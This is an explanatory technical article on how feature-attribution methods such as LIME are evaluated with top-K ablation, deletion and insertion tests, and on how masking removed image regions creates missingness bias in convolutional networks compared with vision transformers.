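# Top-K ablation tests for feature-attribution explanations, and how missing inputs distort them

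## Feature attribution, LIME and the problem of removing an input

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a region of a photograph, influenced the output. Researchers use the scores to debug models and to decide whether to trust a prediction, for example by checking whether a classifier relies on the animal in a picture or on the background. The scores can be wrong, so a common check is the top-K ablation test, which means removing the K highest-scoring parts and seeing whether the prediction changes. Both this test and many attribution methods depend on removing parts of an input, which is hard to do with images.

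Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in pixel values and output one number per class. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes this number as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The class with the highest number is the prediction. ImageNet, the usual collection of training photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a typical classifier outputs 1,000 raw scores, called logits, which a standard formula converts into probabilities that add up to one. The top class may lead by only a small margin. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar and got "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21.

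An attribution explains one of these numbers for one image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) explains that a large positive score means the feature strongly raises the output, a large negative score means it lowers the output, and a score near zero means it had no influence. In the guitar picture, the explanation for the incorrect prediction "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which made the mistake understandable.

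### How LIME works

The explanation of the guitar picture came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. "Model-agnostic" means that anyone who can run the model on new inputs can use LIME, without access to the model's internals. A network that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly around one particular input. LIME fits a linear approximation around that input and uses it as the explanation. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) applied LIME to images as follows.

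1. Divide the image into regions. Their main experiments use squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 regions.
2. Make 1,000 variants of the image, switching each region on or off at random. A region that is on keeps its pixels.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the logit of the class it predicted for the intact image, whichever class comes out on top for the variant.
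4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded score from the pattern of on and off.
5. Read the weight of each region in that formula as its importance, and rank the regions by weight.

The formula in step 4 has the form

score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₁₉₆z₁₉₆

where each z is 1 if the region is on and 0 if it is off. Ridge regression chooses the weights b. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights, which keeps them from swinging wildly when the variants do not pin them down.

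*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes LIME's default software, which divides the image into superpixels (connected patches of similar colour) and gives variants closer to the original more weight in the regression. If a share p of the regions is on, the variant's weight is exp(−(1 − √p)² / 0.125). This is about 0.98 with a tenth of the regions off, 0.50 with half off and 0.14 with three quarters off. Ribeiro and colleagues originally used a different regression, which first selects K regions and then fits weights only for those regions.

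### A worked example

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that when LIME uses many variants, counts them all equally and applies no penalty, the weight of a region is the mean score with the region on minus the mean score with it off. This makes it possible to do LIME by hand.

Take an invented photograph of a dog on a lawn, divided into head, body and grass. Three regions allow eight on/off patterns, and suppose the model's scores for "Labrador" are these:

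| Head | Body | Grass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 9 |
| on | on | off | 8 |
| on | off | on | 7 |
| on | off | off | 6 |
| off | on | on | 4 |
| off | on | off | 4 |
| off | off | on | 1 |
| off | off | off | 1 |

The mean score is (9 + 8 + 7 + 6) / 4 = 7.5 with the head on and (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5 with it off, so the head gets a weight of 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. The same calculation gives 6.25 − 3.75 = 2.5 for the body and 5.25 − 4.75 = 0.5 for the grass. The fitted formula is 1 + 5·head + 2.5·body + 0.5·grass, and the ranking is head, body, grass.

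The formula matches the score of the intact photograph exactly but is off by half a point on four of the eight scores. In the table, the grass adds one point when the head is visible and nothing when it isn't, but a single weight can only represent the average of these two effects.

This averaging matters more when regions are useful only in combination. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one region, that region gets a weight of about 1. If it is spread over two regions, each gets about 1/2, and over three, about 1/4, because switching on one region changes the output only in the quarter of variants where the other two are also on. The weights shrink even though the detector still needs every region. The size of a LIME weight therefore depends on how finely the image is divided, so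 it is safer to compare weights within one division of one image than across images.

Even so, LIME can show people something they would have missed. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME highlight the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

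### What goes where the region was

Seven of the eight rows in the table describe altered images. To get their scores, someone has to choose pixel values to replace the parts that were removed, such as the dog's head.

The problem looks milder with text, since one can delete a word and pass the model a shorter sentence. A convolutional network, the older of the two main designs for image classifiers, can't drop pixels in this way. It slides small filters (grids of learned numbers) across the image, computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter at each position, and passes the results to further layers that do much the same. The filter needs a number for every pixel it covers, and no number means that the pixel is missing. ResNet-50, the convolutional network that Jain and colleagues used in most of their experiments, has the same requirement.

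Removing a region from an image requires putting a replacement value in its place. Many papers call this value the baseline, and they call the absence of a feature "missingness". The usual choices are black, the mean colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region, and Jain and colleagues see no clear justification for any of them.

Black is popular because of a loose intuition that inputs near zero are neutral. Jain and colleagues point out that the choice is still arbitrary if only part of the image is black or if the network has bias terms. Sturmfels and colleagues compare it to recording a missing blood sugar reading as zero. A model that has correctly learned the danger of low blood sugar would treat the zero as a sign that the patient is dying. Black pixels in a photograph can also carry information, because they may show a tyre, a night sky or the back of a killer whale.

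Filling a region with its mean colour, the default in the LIME software, fails in a different way. If the region is already nearly uniform, the fill barely changes it. Garreau and Mardaoui note that such a region can get a weight near zero even if it is important to the prediction. In the example above, an evenly green lawn would look the same after being filled, so its weight would be close to zero even if the model recognised Labradors only by the colour green.

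The more obvious defect of a noise patch is that photographs hardly ever contain one, but it can also happen to resemble the pixels it covers. Blurring leaves some of the evidence in place. Jain and colleagues found that they could still roughly tell the class of an image after blurring all of it.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features. Some insert a neutral value, others average the model's output over many plausible values, and a few train a separate model for each subset of features. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) argues that LIME's greyed-out samples are unrealistic and describes a variant in which an image generator fills the gaps. The results should look more natural, but if the generator fills a gap in a dog with more dog,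 it has not removed the feature being tested. Feature rankings often change with the choice of fill.

The newer design, the vision transformer (ViT), allows a different kind of removal. It cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Each self-attention layer can combine information from all the tokens at once, whereas a convolutional network has to pass information between distant parts of an image through many layers. Self-attention works on any number of tokens, so one can leave out the tokens of unwanted patches without replacing them. This is called token dropping. Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 mainly with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million parameters).

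### Strange inputs

More fundamentally, replacement values produce out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model was trained on. We can't predict how a classifier will behave on a photograph with 98 black squares in it from its accuracy on ordinary photographs. If the score for "Labrador" falls when the dog's head is blacked out, the cause may be the missing head or the added black shape, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

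Unrealistic inputs can reveal differences in how models compute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and supposes that the two are always equal in the data. A second model that squares x₁ and ignores x₂ would give the same outputs on all real data. But if x₂ is changed from 1 to 0 while x₁ stays at 1, the first model's output falls from 1 to 0 and the second's stays at 1. Neither model was trained on inputs like (1, 0), however, so this difference may have little bearing on cases that actually occur. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour setting features to new values even when the resulting combination is unrealistic, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object to judging a model at points outside the data. That objection seems more pressing for image classifiers, because almost every masked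 image is such a point.

### Faithfulness without an answer key

All this puts faithfulness at risk, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would point to. A person would point to the animal's face, but the wolf classifier used the patch of snow, so the faithful explanation is the snow.

For a deep network, there is usually no list of correct importance scores against which to check an explanation's faithfulness. Samek and colleagues explain that an expert could write such a list only by already understanding how the network decides, which would make the explanation unnecessary. Comparing methods with each other does not establish faithfulness either. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the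 same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement).

In some experiments, researchers know at least some of the features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions on product reviews, restricting them to at most ten words per review, so that the words each model used were known exactly. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. This is good evidence for LIME on small text models, but these models take a list of which words occur, and a review that lacks a given word is normal, so the experiment avoids the difficulty of removing part of an image. Other researchers plant an artificial shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether an explanation finds it. This gives them a correct answer for the planted feature, but the rest of the model's reasoning remains unknown.

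For an ordinary network trained on ordinary photographs, evaluators mostly judge an explanation by how the model behaves. They remove the regions that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. This again requires filling the removed regions with replacement values, which may have distorted the explanation and can also distort its evaluation.

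## How the top-K ablation test works

The top-K ablation test measures how quickly a model's predictions change as an evaluator removes regions in ranked order, starting from the top. The test has four steps for one image and one explanation.

1. Rank the regions by attribution score, highest first.
2. Fill the K highest-ranked regions with the replacement value.
3. Run the model on the altered image.
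4. Record whether the predicted class is the same as for the intact image.

The evaluator repeats these steps for many images and several values of K. A prediction "flips" when the predicted class changes. Jain and colleagues, who call this the "top-K ablation test", count an explanation as better if predictions flip faster as K increases.

Step 4 compares the new prediction with the model's original prediction, not with the correct label. If the model mistook a Labrador for a golden retriever, the explanation is for "golden retriever", and the test checks how soon the model stops predicting it. Step 1 can rank regions by signed score, which leaves those with negative weights until last. Sarpong and Commey instead describe ranking features by magnitude, which may put negatively weighted regions near the top. Removing evidence against a class tends to raise its score, so ranking by magnitude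 can delay a flip in the prediction.

### The retained fraction

For N images, the result at each K is the retained fraction:

R(K) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ c(xᵢ without its top K regions) = c(xᵢ) ]

Here c(x) is the class the model predicts for image x, and the bracket is 1 if the two classes agree and 0 otherwise. The flip rate is 1 − R(K).

The results are plotted as R(K) against K. Every curve starts at 1, because no prediction can flip before anything is removed, and a good ranking makes the curve fall steeply at the start. With black as the replacement value, all curves also end at the same point, so rankings can differ only between the two endpoints. Once all 196 regions are black, every image is identical and gets the same class, so the retained fraction is the share of images that the model originally assigned to that class. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, that is around 0.001 if the original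 predictions are spread evenly.

If no prediction flips back after flipping once, the area under this curve, computed by adding up R(K) from K = 0 onwards, is the average number of regions one has to remove to flip the prediction.

### Five images and a random control

Take five invented photographs, each with a good ranking and a random ranking of its regions:

| Photograph | Good, K = 1 | Good, K = 2 | Good, K = 3 | Random, K = 1 | Random, K = 2 | Random, K = 3 |
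|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | flipped | flipped | flipped | kept | kept | kept |
| School bus | flipped | flipped | flipped | kept | kept | kept |
| Goldfish | kept | flipped | flipped | kept | kept | flipped |
| Teapot | kept | kept | flipped | kept | flipped | kept |
| Albatross | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| **Retained fraction** | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.2** | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.8** |

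A prediction can change and then change back. Under the random ranking, the prediction for the teapot image changes at K = 2 and returns to the original class at K = 3, which could happen if the third region held evidence for the competing class. The prediction for the albatross image stays the same after all three removals, even under the good ranking. Perhaps the bird fills ten regions, in which case removing any three would not have been enough to change the prediction.

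A retained fraction therefore means little on its own. The random ranking serves as a control because it is tested on the same images, with the same K and replacement value. In the table, the good ranking's retained fractions are lower than the random ranking's by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. If the random ranking had also scored 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the good ranking's scores would not be evidence that the explanation had identified important features.

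A random ranking should flip some predictions even if removal works perfectly. Suppose a prediction depends on a single region out of 196. Twenty randomly chosen regions will include it about 10 percent of the time. If the prediction instead depends on five regions, and losing any one of them flips it, twenty random regions will include at least one of the five about 42 percent of the time. Random rankings can therefore flip predictions quickly because the predictions are fragile, as well as because the removal is faulty.

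### Where the test comes from

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed the general procedure for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Their procedure extended an earlier method that switched individual black-and-white pixels to the opposite value, so some researchers still call the test "pixel-flipping".

They compared three ways of making a heatmap, a picture of the attribution scores. Sensitivity maps use gradients, which show how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Deconvolution projects the network's output back through its layers to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) splits the class score into shares and passes them back layer by layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the score.

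The experiment used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and from MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. The researchers replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with uniform random noise, starting with the most relevant location. Each square covered 0.157 percent of the image, so 100 steps replaced 15.7 percent. They repeated the process ten times to average out random variation in the noise. They chose noise because they wanted to count a region as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

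They recorded the fall in the class score instead of counting flips, and summarised it as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · average over images of Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x after k steps) ], with k from 0 to L

Here f is the class score and L is the number of steps. Suppose the score starts at 10 and three removals bring it to 6, 4 and 3. The drops from the starting score are 0, 4, 6 and 7, and the AOPC is their average, 17/4 = 4.25. Another ranking that takes the score through 9 and 7 to the same 3 gets only 11/4 = 2.75, because the AOPC is higher when the score drops early.

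LRP got the highest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second, clearly ahead of random order. Sebastian Bach, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier led the work that introduced LRP. The paper argues that the test gives LRP no special advantage, because removing regions in order of relevance is unrelated to the rule LRP uses to divide up the score.

Sensitivity maps came last, and on SUN397 they scored below random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to off-distribution data. They used a classifier trained on MIT Places for both scene collections, so the SUN397 photographs were further from its training data, where its gradients may be erratic. On the MIT Places test images, the same classifier's sensitivity maps beat random order, at least over the first steps. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two collections may differ in other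 ways. The explanation also concerns the photographs before any squares are replaced with noise, which moves the images still further from the training data.

The lead over random order was much smaller on the scene collections than on ImageNet. Samek and colleagues suggest that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so random squares also cover some of it. In another experiment, on small images, they found that the AOPC rose with a network's accuracy during training. A difference in AOPC between two models can therefore reflect the models as much as the explanations, so it is safer to compare explanations of the same model.

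### Related scores

Later researchers changed the order of removal, the starting image or the quantity they record:

| Score | Procedure | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Retained fraction | Remove the top K regions and check whether the class is unchanged | lower |
| AOPC | Remove the most relevant regions first and average the fall in the class score | higher |
| Least-relevant-first curve | Remove regions from the bottom of the ranking upwards and track the class score | higher |
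| Deletion AUC | Remove pixels from the top until none are left and take the area under the probability curve | lower |
| Insertion AUC | Restore pixels from the top to a blurred or blank image and take the same area | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the selected features and take the fall in probability | higher |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the selected features and take the fall in probability | lower |

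Removing the least relevant regions first shows whether the bottom of the ranking is unimportant. An evaluator can also plot the curves for least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first removal and take the area between them. This area is zero on average for a random ranking, because reversing a random order gives another random order, so the score already includes a comparison with chance.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion AUC (area under the curve) in *RISE*. For deletion, they set pixels to zero. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because a model might classify an oval patch restored to a plain canvas as a balloon. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their own method, which averages random masks weighted by the model's output, got a deletion AUC of 0.108 (lower is better). LIME got 0.122, the gradient-based method Grad-CAM 0.123, and a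 method that slides a covering square over the image 0.142. The results table has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much better than chance these methods are.

A deletion AUC is also easy to misread, because curves with different shapes can have the same area. An AUC of 0.27 could mean that the probability stayed at 1 until 27 percent of the pixels were deleted and then dropped abruptly to 0, or that it declined steadily from 1 and reached 0 after 54 percent. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an AUC of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross as meaning that about 27 percent of the pixels must be deleted before the model completely stops recognizing the bird. That would be right in the first case but not in the second.

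Deletion and insertion can favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps test the model on images close to the original photograph, while insertion starts far from it. The paper also reports that sharply concentrated maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from text models, for which DeYoung and colleagues defined them in *ERASER* (2019). If s is the probability of the predicted class and R the set of selected words, then

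comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank explanations differently. For example, a model might assign a "Labrador" probability of 0.9 to a photograph of two Labradors on a lawn. Removing one dog leaves the probability at 0.9 because the other dog is still there, and keeping only that dog gives 0.8. Removing the lawn lowers it to 0.6, and keeping only the lawn gives 0.2. An explanation that selects one dog therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.1, while one that selects the lawn has 0.3 and 0.7. The lawn scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better.

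Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible in general. They argue that the two scores measure different things, rather than one being a faulty measure of the other's target. An evaluator has to decide whether the explanation is supposed to claim that the prediction depends on these features or that these features are enough for the prediction. The top-K ablation test checks the claim about dependence.

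### Flips and probabilities

Counting flips misses any change that leaves the same class on top. If removing a region lowers the probability of "Labrador" from 0.99 to 0.55, the test records no change. In the guitar picture, the top class led by only eight percentage points, so a drop of nine could be enough for a flip. The flip rate therefore depends on the model's initial confidence as well as the quality of the ranking.

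The average fall in probability does not show how many decisions changed. A mean fall of 0.3 could come from every image dropping from 0.9 to 0.6, which changes no decisions, or from a third of the images dropping from 0.9 to 0 while the rest stay the same.

Probabilities also depend on how a model scales its outputs. In a two-class model, for example, removing a region might reduce the top logit's lead from 6 to 2, which lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.881, a loss of 0.12. Halving all the logits would not change any decisions, but the lead would now fall from 3 to 1 and the probability from 0.953 to 0.731, a loss of 0.22. The same ranking would score almost twice as high on probability loss, even though the flip count stays the same.

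All eight metrics that Shanklin and colleagues compare use the model's score for the class, and none counts changes in the predicted class. Other researchers use the point at which the predicted class changes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) mentions the Minimal Deletion Set, the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class, and *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a test that drops words in order of importance until the prediction changes.

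*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) notes that the curve can show either probability or accuracy. Both come from the same runs of the model, so there is little reason to choose only one. Neither records which class the model predicts instead, so a Labrador reclassified as a golden retriever counts the same as one reclassified as a crossword puzzle.

### The test in 2026

Researchers still routinely use these scores to compare explanation methods. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods on three image collections and two classifiers, using deletion and insertion curves of 100 steps with the mean colour as the replacement value. Many of the methods are versions of integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph. The standard version, with a black reference image, had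 an average deletion AUC of 0.264, compared with 0.090 when averaging over 16 random-noise reference images. Kavak and Wachinger tested the differences behind their main claims image by image and corrected for the number of comparisons, which is good evidence that some methods beat others. But their main table, like the one in *RISE*, doesn't include a random ranking.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, used both orders of removal. Their method looks for a small set of pixels that preserves the model's output. On one vision transformer, it reached an insertion AUC of 0.822 and a deletion AUC of 0.257, and they also report the difference, 0.565. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) lists insertion and deletion curves, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC as the common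 tests.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) treats the random control most explicitly. Kechyn trained a network on 174,685 sales series from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. A forecast is a number and has no class to flip, so he measured how far it moved as he masked parts of the past data, once in order of attribution and once in random order. For each of 30 randomly chosen series, he took the gap between the two curves of forecast movement.

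The mean gap on deletion was 0.217, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across series. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 30 gives a standard error of 0.044, so the mean is almost five standard errors above zero (p ≈ 0.00003). The mean gap on insertion was larger, at 0.271, but its standard deviation of 0.44 makes the evidence weaker (p ≈ 0.003). Both results held in repeat evaluations with five random seeds.

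This is strong evidence that the attributions beat random order on average, but much weaker evidence about any single forecast, as Kechyn stresses. If the gaps were normally distributed with these means and spreads, random order would beat the attributions for nearly one series in five on deletion and more than one in four on insertion.

### The argument behind the test

Petsiuk and colleagues justify deletion with the intuition that removing the cause of a decision will force the model to change it. For the top-K ablation test, we can spell the argument out in three premises:

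1. Removing a region takes away the evidence in that region and does nothing else that matters to the model.
2. If the prediction then flips, the model was relying on that evidence.
3. If one ranking flips predictions faster than another, it is therefore better at identifying the evidence the model relies on.

The second premise is reasonable if the first is true, but a prediction that doesn't flip is not evidence that the model ignored the removed regions. In the photograph with two Labradors, removing one dog doesn't change the prediction, although the model plainly uses dogs to recognise Labradors. A flip at K = 20 also shows only that the model relied on something in the 20 regions as a group, and some of them may have contributed nothing.

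The third premise makes it fairly easy for an explanation to count as "better". Kavak and Wachinger included deconvolution as a check and found that it produced almost the same map for a randomly chosen wrong class as for the right one (a similarity of 0.9999, where 1 is identical). Yet its deletion AUC on ResNet-50 was 0.158, better (lower) than the 0.264 of standard integrated gradients, though the 0.264 is an average that also includes a second classifier. A map that outlines the main object can cover the pixels the prediction depends on without showing why the model chose that class over another.

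Missingness bias undermines the first premise. It is a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by how features are removed rather than by the loss of the information they carried. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) observe that many attribution methods rely on the assumption that removal is neutral. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises the same problem for tests that alter pixels. If removal is not neutral, a flipped prediction no longer shows that the model relied on the removed features, and the other two premises lose their support.

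The random control helps, but only up to a point. Suppose that at some K the filled area alone flips a share m of the predictions, and that the loss of evidence independently flips a share e. The retained fraction is then (1 − m)(1 − e), and the gap between a real ranking and a random one is

(1 − m) · (e for the real ranking − e for the random ranking)

Suppose lost evidence flips half the predictions under the explanation's ranking and a tenth under a random ranking. Without bias from the filled area, the retained fractions are 0.5 and 0.9, a gap of 0.4. If the filled area alone flips 90 percent of the predictions, the retained fractions fall to 0.05 and 0.09, a gap of 0.04. The explanation is as good as before, but the test now barely separates it from a random ranking.

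This calculation assumes that both rankings cause the same amount of bias. They may not, because the top regions of an explanation often cluster on one object while random regions are scattered across the image. If scattered regions disturb the model more than a compact block does, a random ranking could flip predictions faster than a correct explanation.

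## Missingness bias: when the masked area drives the prediction

Jain and colleagues took a photograph of a flatworm that ResNet-50 classified correctly and blacked out randomly chosen patches. The network then predicted "crossword puzzle". Other choices of patches gave "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Scattered black squares do look a bit like a crossword, but the new prediction doesn't show which patches mattered for "flatworm".

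This is an example of missingness bias, the systematic shift caused by the removal itself. The shift can leave the predicted class unchanged and even raise its score. In an example from *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), covering some of the farmland in a remote-sensing image with a black rectangle raises the score for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. A method that measures importance by the fall in the score would give that piece of farmland −0.09, as if it were evidence against farmland.

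### What the bias is not

Losing real evidence also changes predictions, as it should. For example, a model should stop predicting "flatworm" when black patches cover the whole flatworm. Missingness bias is the better explanation if the prediction changes while the object is still in view, or if covering plain background changes it almost as often as covering the object.

A model can also do badly on masked photographs without being biased towards any class. Suppose two classifiers each get 40 of 100 masked photographs right. One spreads its 60 mistakes over dozens of classes, while the other predicts "maze" all 60 times. Only the second has a systematic bias. This matters for explanations because scattered errors partly cancel out over LIME's 1,000 variants, but a consistent bias towards one class does not.

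A model's confidence is miscalibrated when its probabilities don't match how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives a class a probability of 0.8, that class is correct about 80 percent of the time. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that common classifiers for images and tables are badly calibrated on the masked inputs that explanation methods use. But a model can be far too confident and still predict each class as often as it should. Temperature scaling, the usual remedy for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one positive number. This keeps the logits in the same order, so it cannot correct a prediction that masking has changed to another class.

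### Measuring the shift

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. If p(c) is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share of masked inputs, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D = Σ q(c) · ln( q(c) / p(c) )

with the sum running over all classes. It is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

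Take 100 invented brain scans. On the clean scans, a model predicts "healthy" 50 times and "tumour" 50 times. After masking, it predicts "healthy" 80 times and "tumour" 20 times. Then

D = 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

The measure rises slowly at first. It would be 0.02 for a 60/40 split, 0.08 for 70/30, 0.37 for 90/10, and 0.69 if every prediction were "healthy".

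Jain and colleagues instead tracked the entropy of the predicted classes, H = −Σ q(c) · ln q(c), which is high when predictions are spread evenly and zero when they all fall on one class. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over C classes, D equals ln C − H, so D rises by as much as entropy falls. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the highest possible entropy is ln 1000, or 6.91. If half of all predictions went to "maze" and the rest stayed evenly spread, entropy would fall to 4.15.

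Both measures can be misleading because they use only totals. If masking moved 20 scans from "tumour" to "healthy" and another 20 the other way, D would be zero despite 40 changed predictions. D can also be large without any bias. If the black patches covered every tumour, a perfect model would predict "healthy" every time and score 0.69. A high D is therefore good evidence of bias only if something else rules out the possibility that masking hid the tumours.

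Decker and colleagues proved a formula that separates several of these effects. They define the predictive power of a set of visible features as the amount by which seeing them reduces the model's average loss, compared with an input in which every feature is masked. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The formula is

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

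- Baseline bias is the KL divergence between the true class frequencies and the model's probabilities for a fully masked input.
- Information is how much the model's output on the visible features reduces uncertainty about the correct class.
- Calibration error is the mismatch between the model's probabilities on those features and the actual class frequencies.

Suppose half of all patients are healthy, but the model gives an entirely black scan a 0.9 probability of "healthy". The baseline bias is then 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51, and every set of features gets this much credit because the model's prediction for the black scan was poor. This credit doesn't change the order of the sets because it is the same for all of them, but calibration error can change the order because it differs between sets.

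"Baseline bias" in this formula is narrower than missingness bias because it concerns only the fully masked input. If the model were biased towards predicting "healthy" on partly masked scans, that bias would appear in the formula as calibration error, and also as lost information if it made the scans harder to tell apart.

### The ImageNet experiments

Jain and colleagues gave the first systematic account of the bias. They used 10,000 photographs, every fifth image in ImageNet's validation set, and removed 16-by-16-pixel patches step by step. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the tokens for ViT-S. They trained both models with only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation (random changes to the training images), so neither model was trained on images with missing patches.

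They removed patches at random, most salient first, or least salient first, and each time removed the same patches in the same order for both models. They measured a patch's salience as its average value in a saliency map from a standard ResNet-50. This measure is rough, but salient patches tend to lie in the foreground.

When half the patches were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Only about ten of the 10,000 photographs show a maze, so nearly all the "maze" predictions had to be wrong. The entropy of ResNet-50's predictions fell steeply as more patches were blacked out, while ViT-S's predictions remained spread almost evenly over the classes.

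ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. This is evidence against lost information as the main cause, though not conclusive on its own, since a network may use the background. ViT-S kept most of its predictions after the same patches were removed, so the remaining pixels were enough for at least one model to recognise the object. A network that had lost some useful background would also be more likely to confuse one animal with another than to predict "maze".

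When a prediction changed, Jain and colleagues measured how close the new class was to the original one in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Two breeds of dog are close together in it, while a dog and a crossword are far apart. By the time a quarter of the image was black (49 of the 196 patches), ResNet-50's new classes were mostly unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S's new classes were still related, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. The similarity averages leave out unchanged predictions, so they don't cover the same photographs for both models, but that alone doesn't easily explain the gap.

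Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and found something odd about the order of removal. Removing random patches should do less damage than removing the most salient ones first, because it leaves more of the object visible at each step. With square black patches it did more. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy averaged over the whole course of removal, for square patches and for irregular segments that follow the outlines in the image:

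| Order of removal | Square patches | Irregular segments |
|---|---|---|
| Least salient first | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Most salient first | 0.34 | 0.12 |

With irregular segments, the removal methods rank as the loss of evidence would predict. With squares, random removal harms predictions by far the most, even though it removes less of the object. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares resemble a maze or crossword, while salient patches mostly adjoin one another and form a more compact block. This is probably the clearest sign that the mask's pattern can affect predictions more than the loss of content does. The random control can therefore suffer more from missingness bias than the explanation it is meant to check.

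### Other fills, shapes and datasets

Jain and colleagues repeated their measurements under many other conditions:

| Change | Result for the convolutional network |
|---|---|
| Mean colour of the dataset, a random colour per image, or a random colour per pixel | Much the same as with black |
| Blurring the patches | Bias weaker but still present |
| Patches 14, 28, 32 or 56 pixels wide | Bias at every size, weaker for very large patches |
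| Blacking out 50 superpixels in images with more than 130 | Strong bias |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, VGG-16 | Same pattern as ResNet-50 |
| A ResNet-50 trained to withstand small deliberate pixel changes | Same pattern |
| CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes | Predictions flip faster than ViT-S's |

Blur may have a weaker effect because it disturbs the network less, or only because it removes less information. CIFAR-10's classes are all animals and vehicles, so it has no class like maze or crossword for a masked image to resemble. The faster flips on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that the bias doesn't require a class that looks like the mask. But this experiment counted only flips under random removal, so it is weaker evidence about the cause than the ImageNet results.

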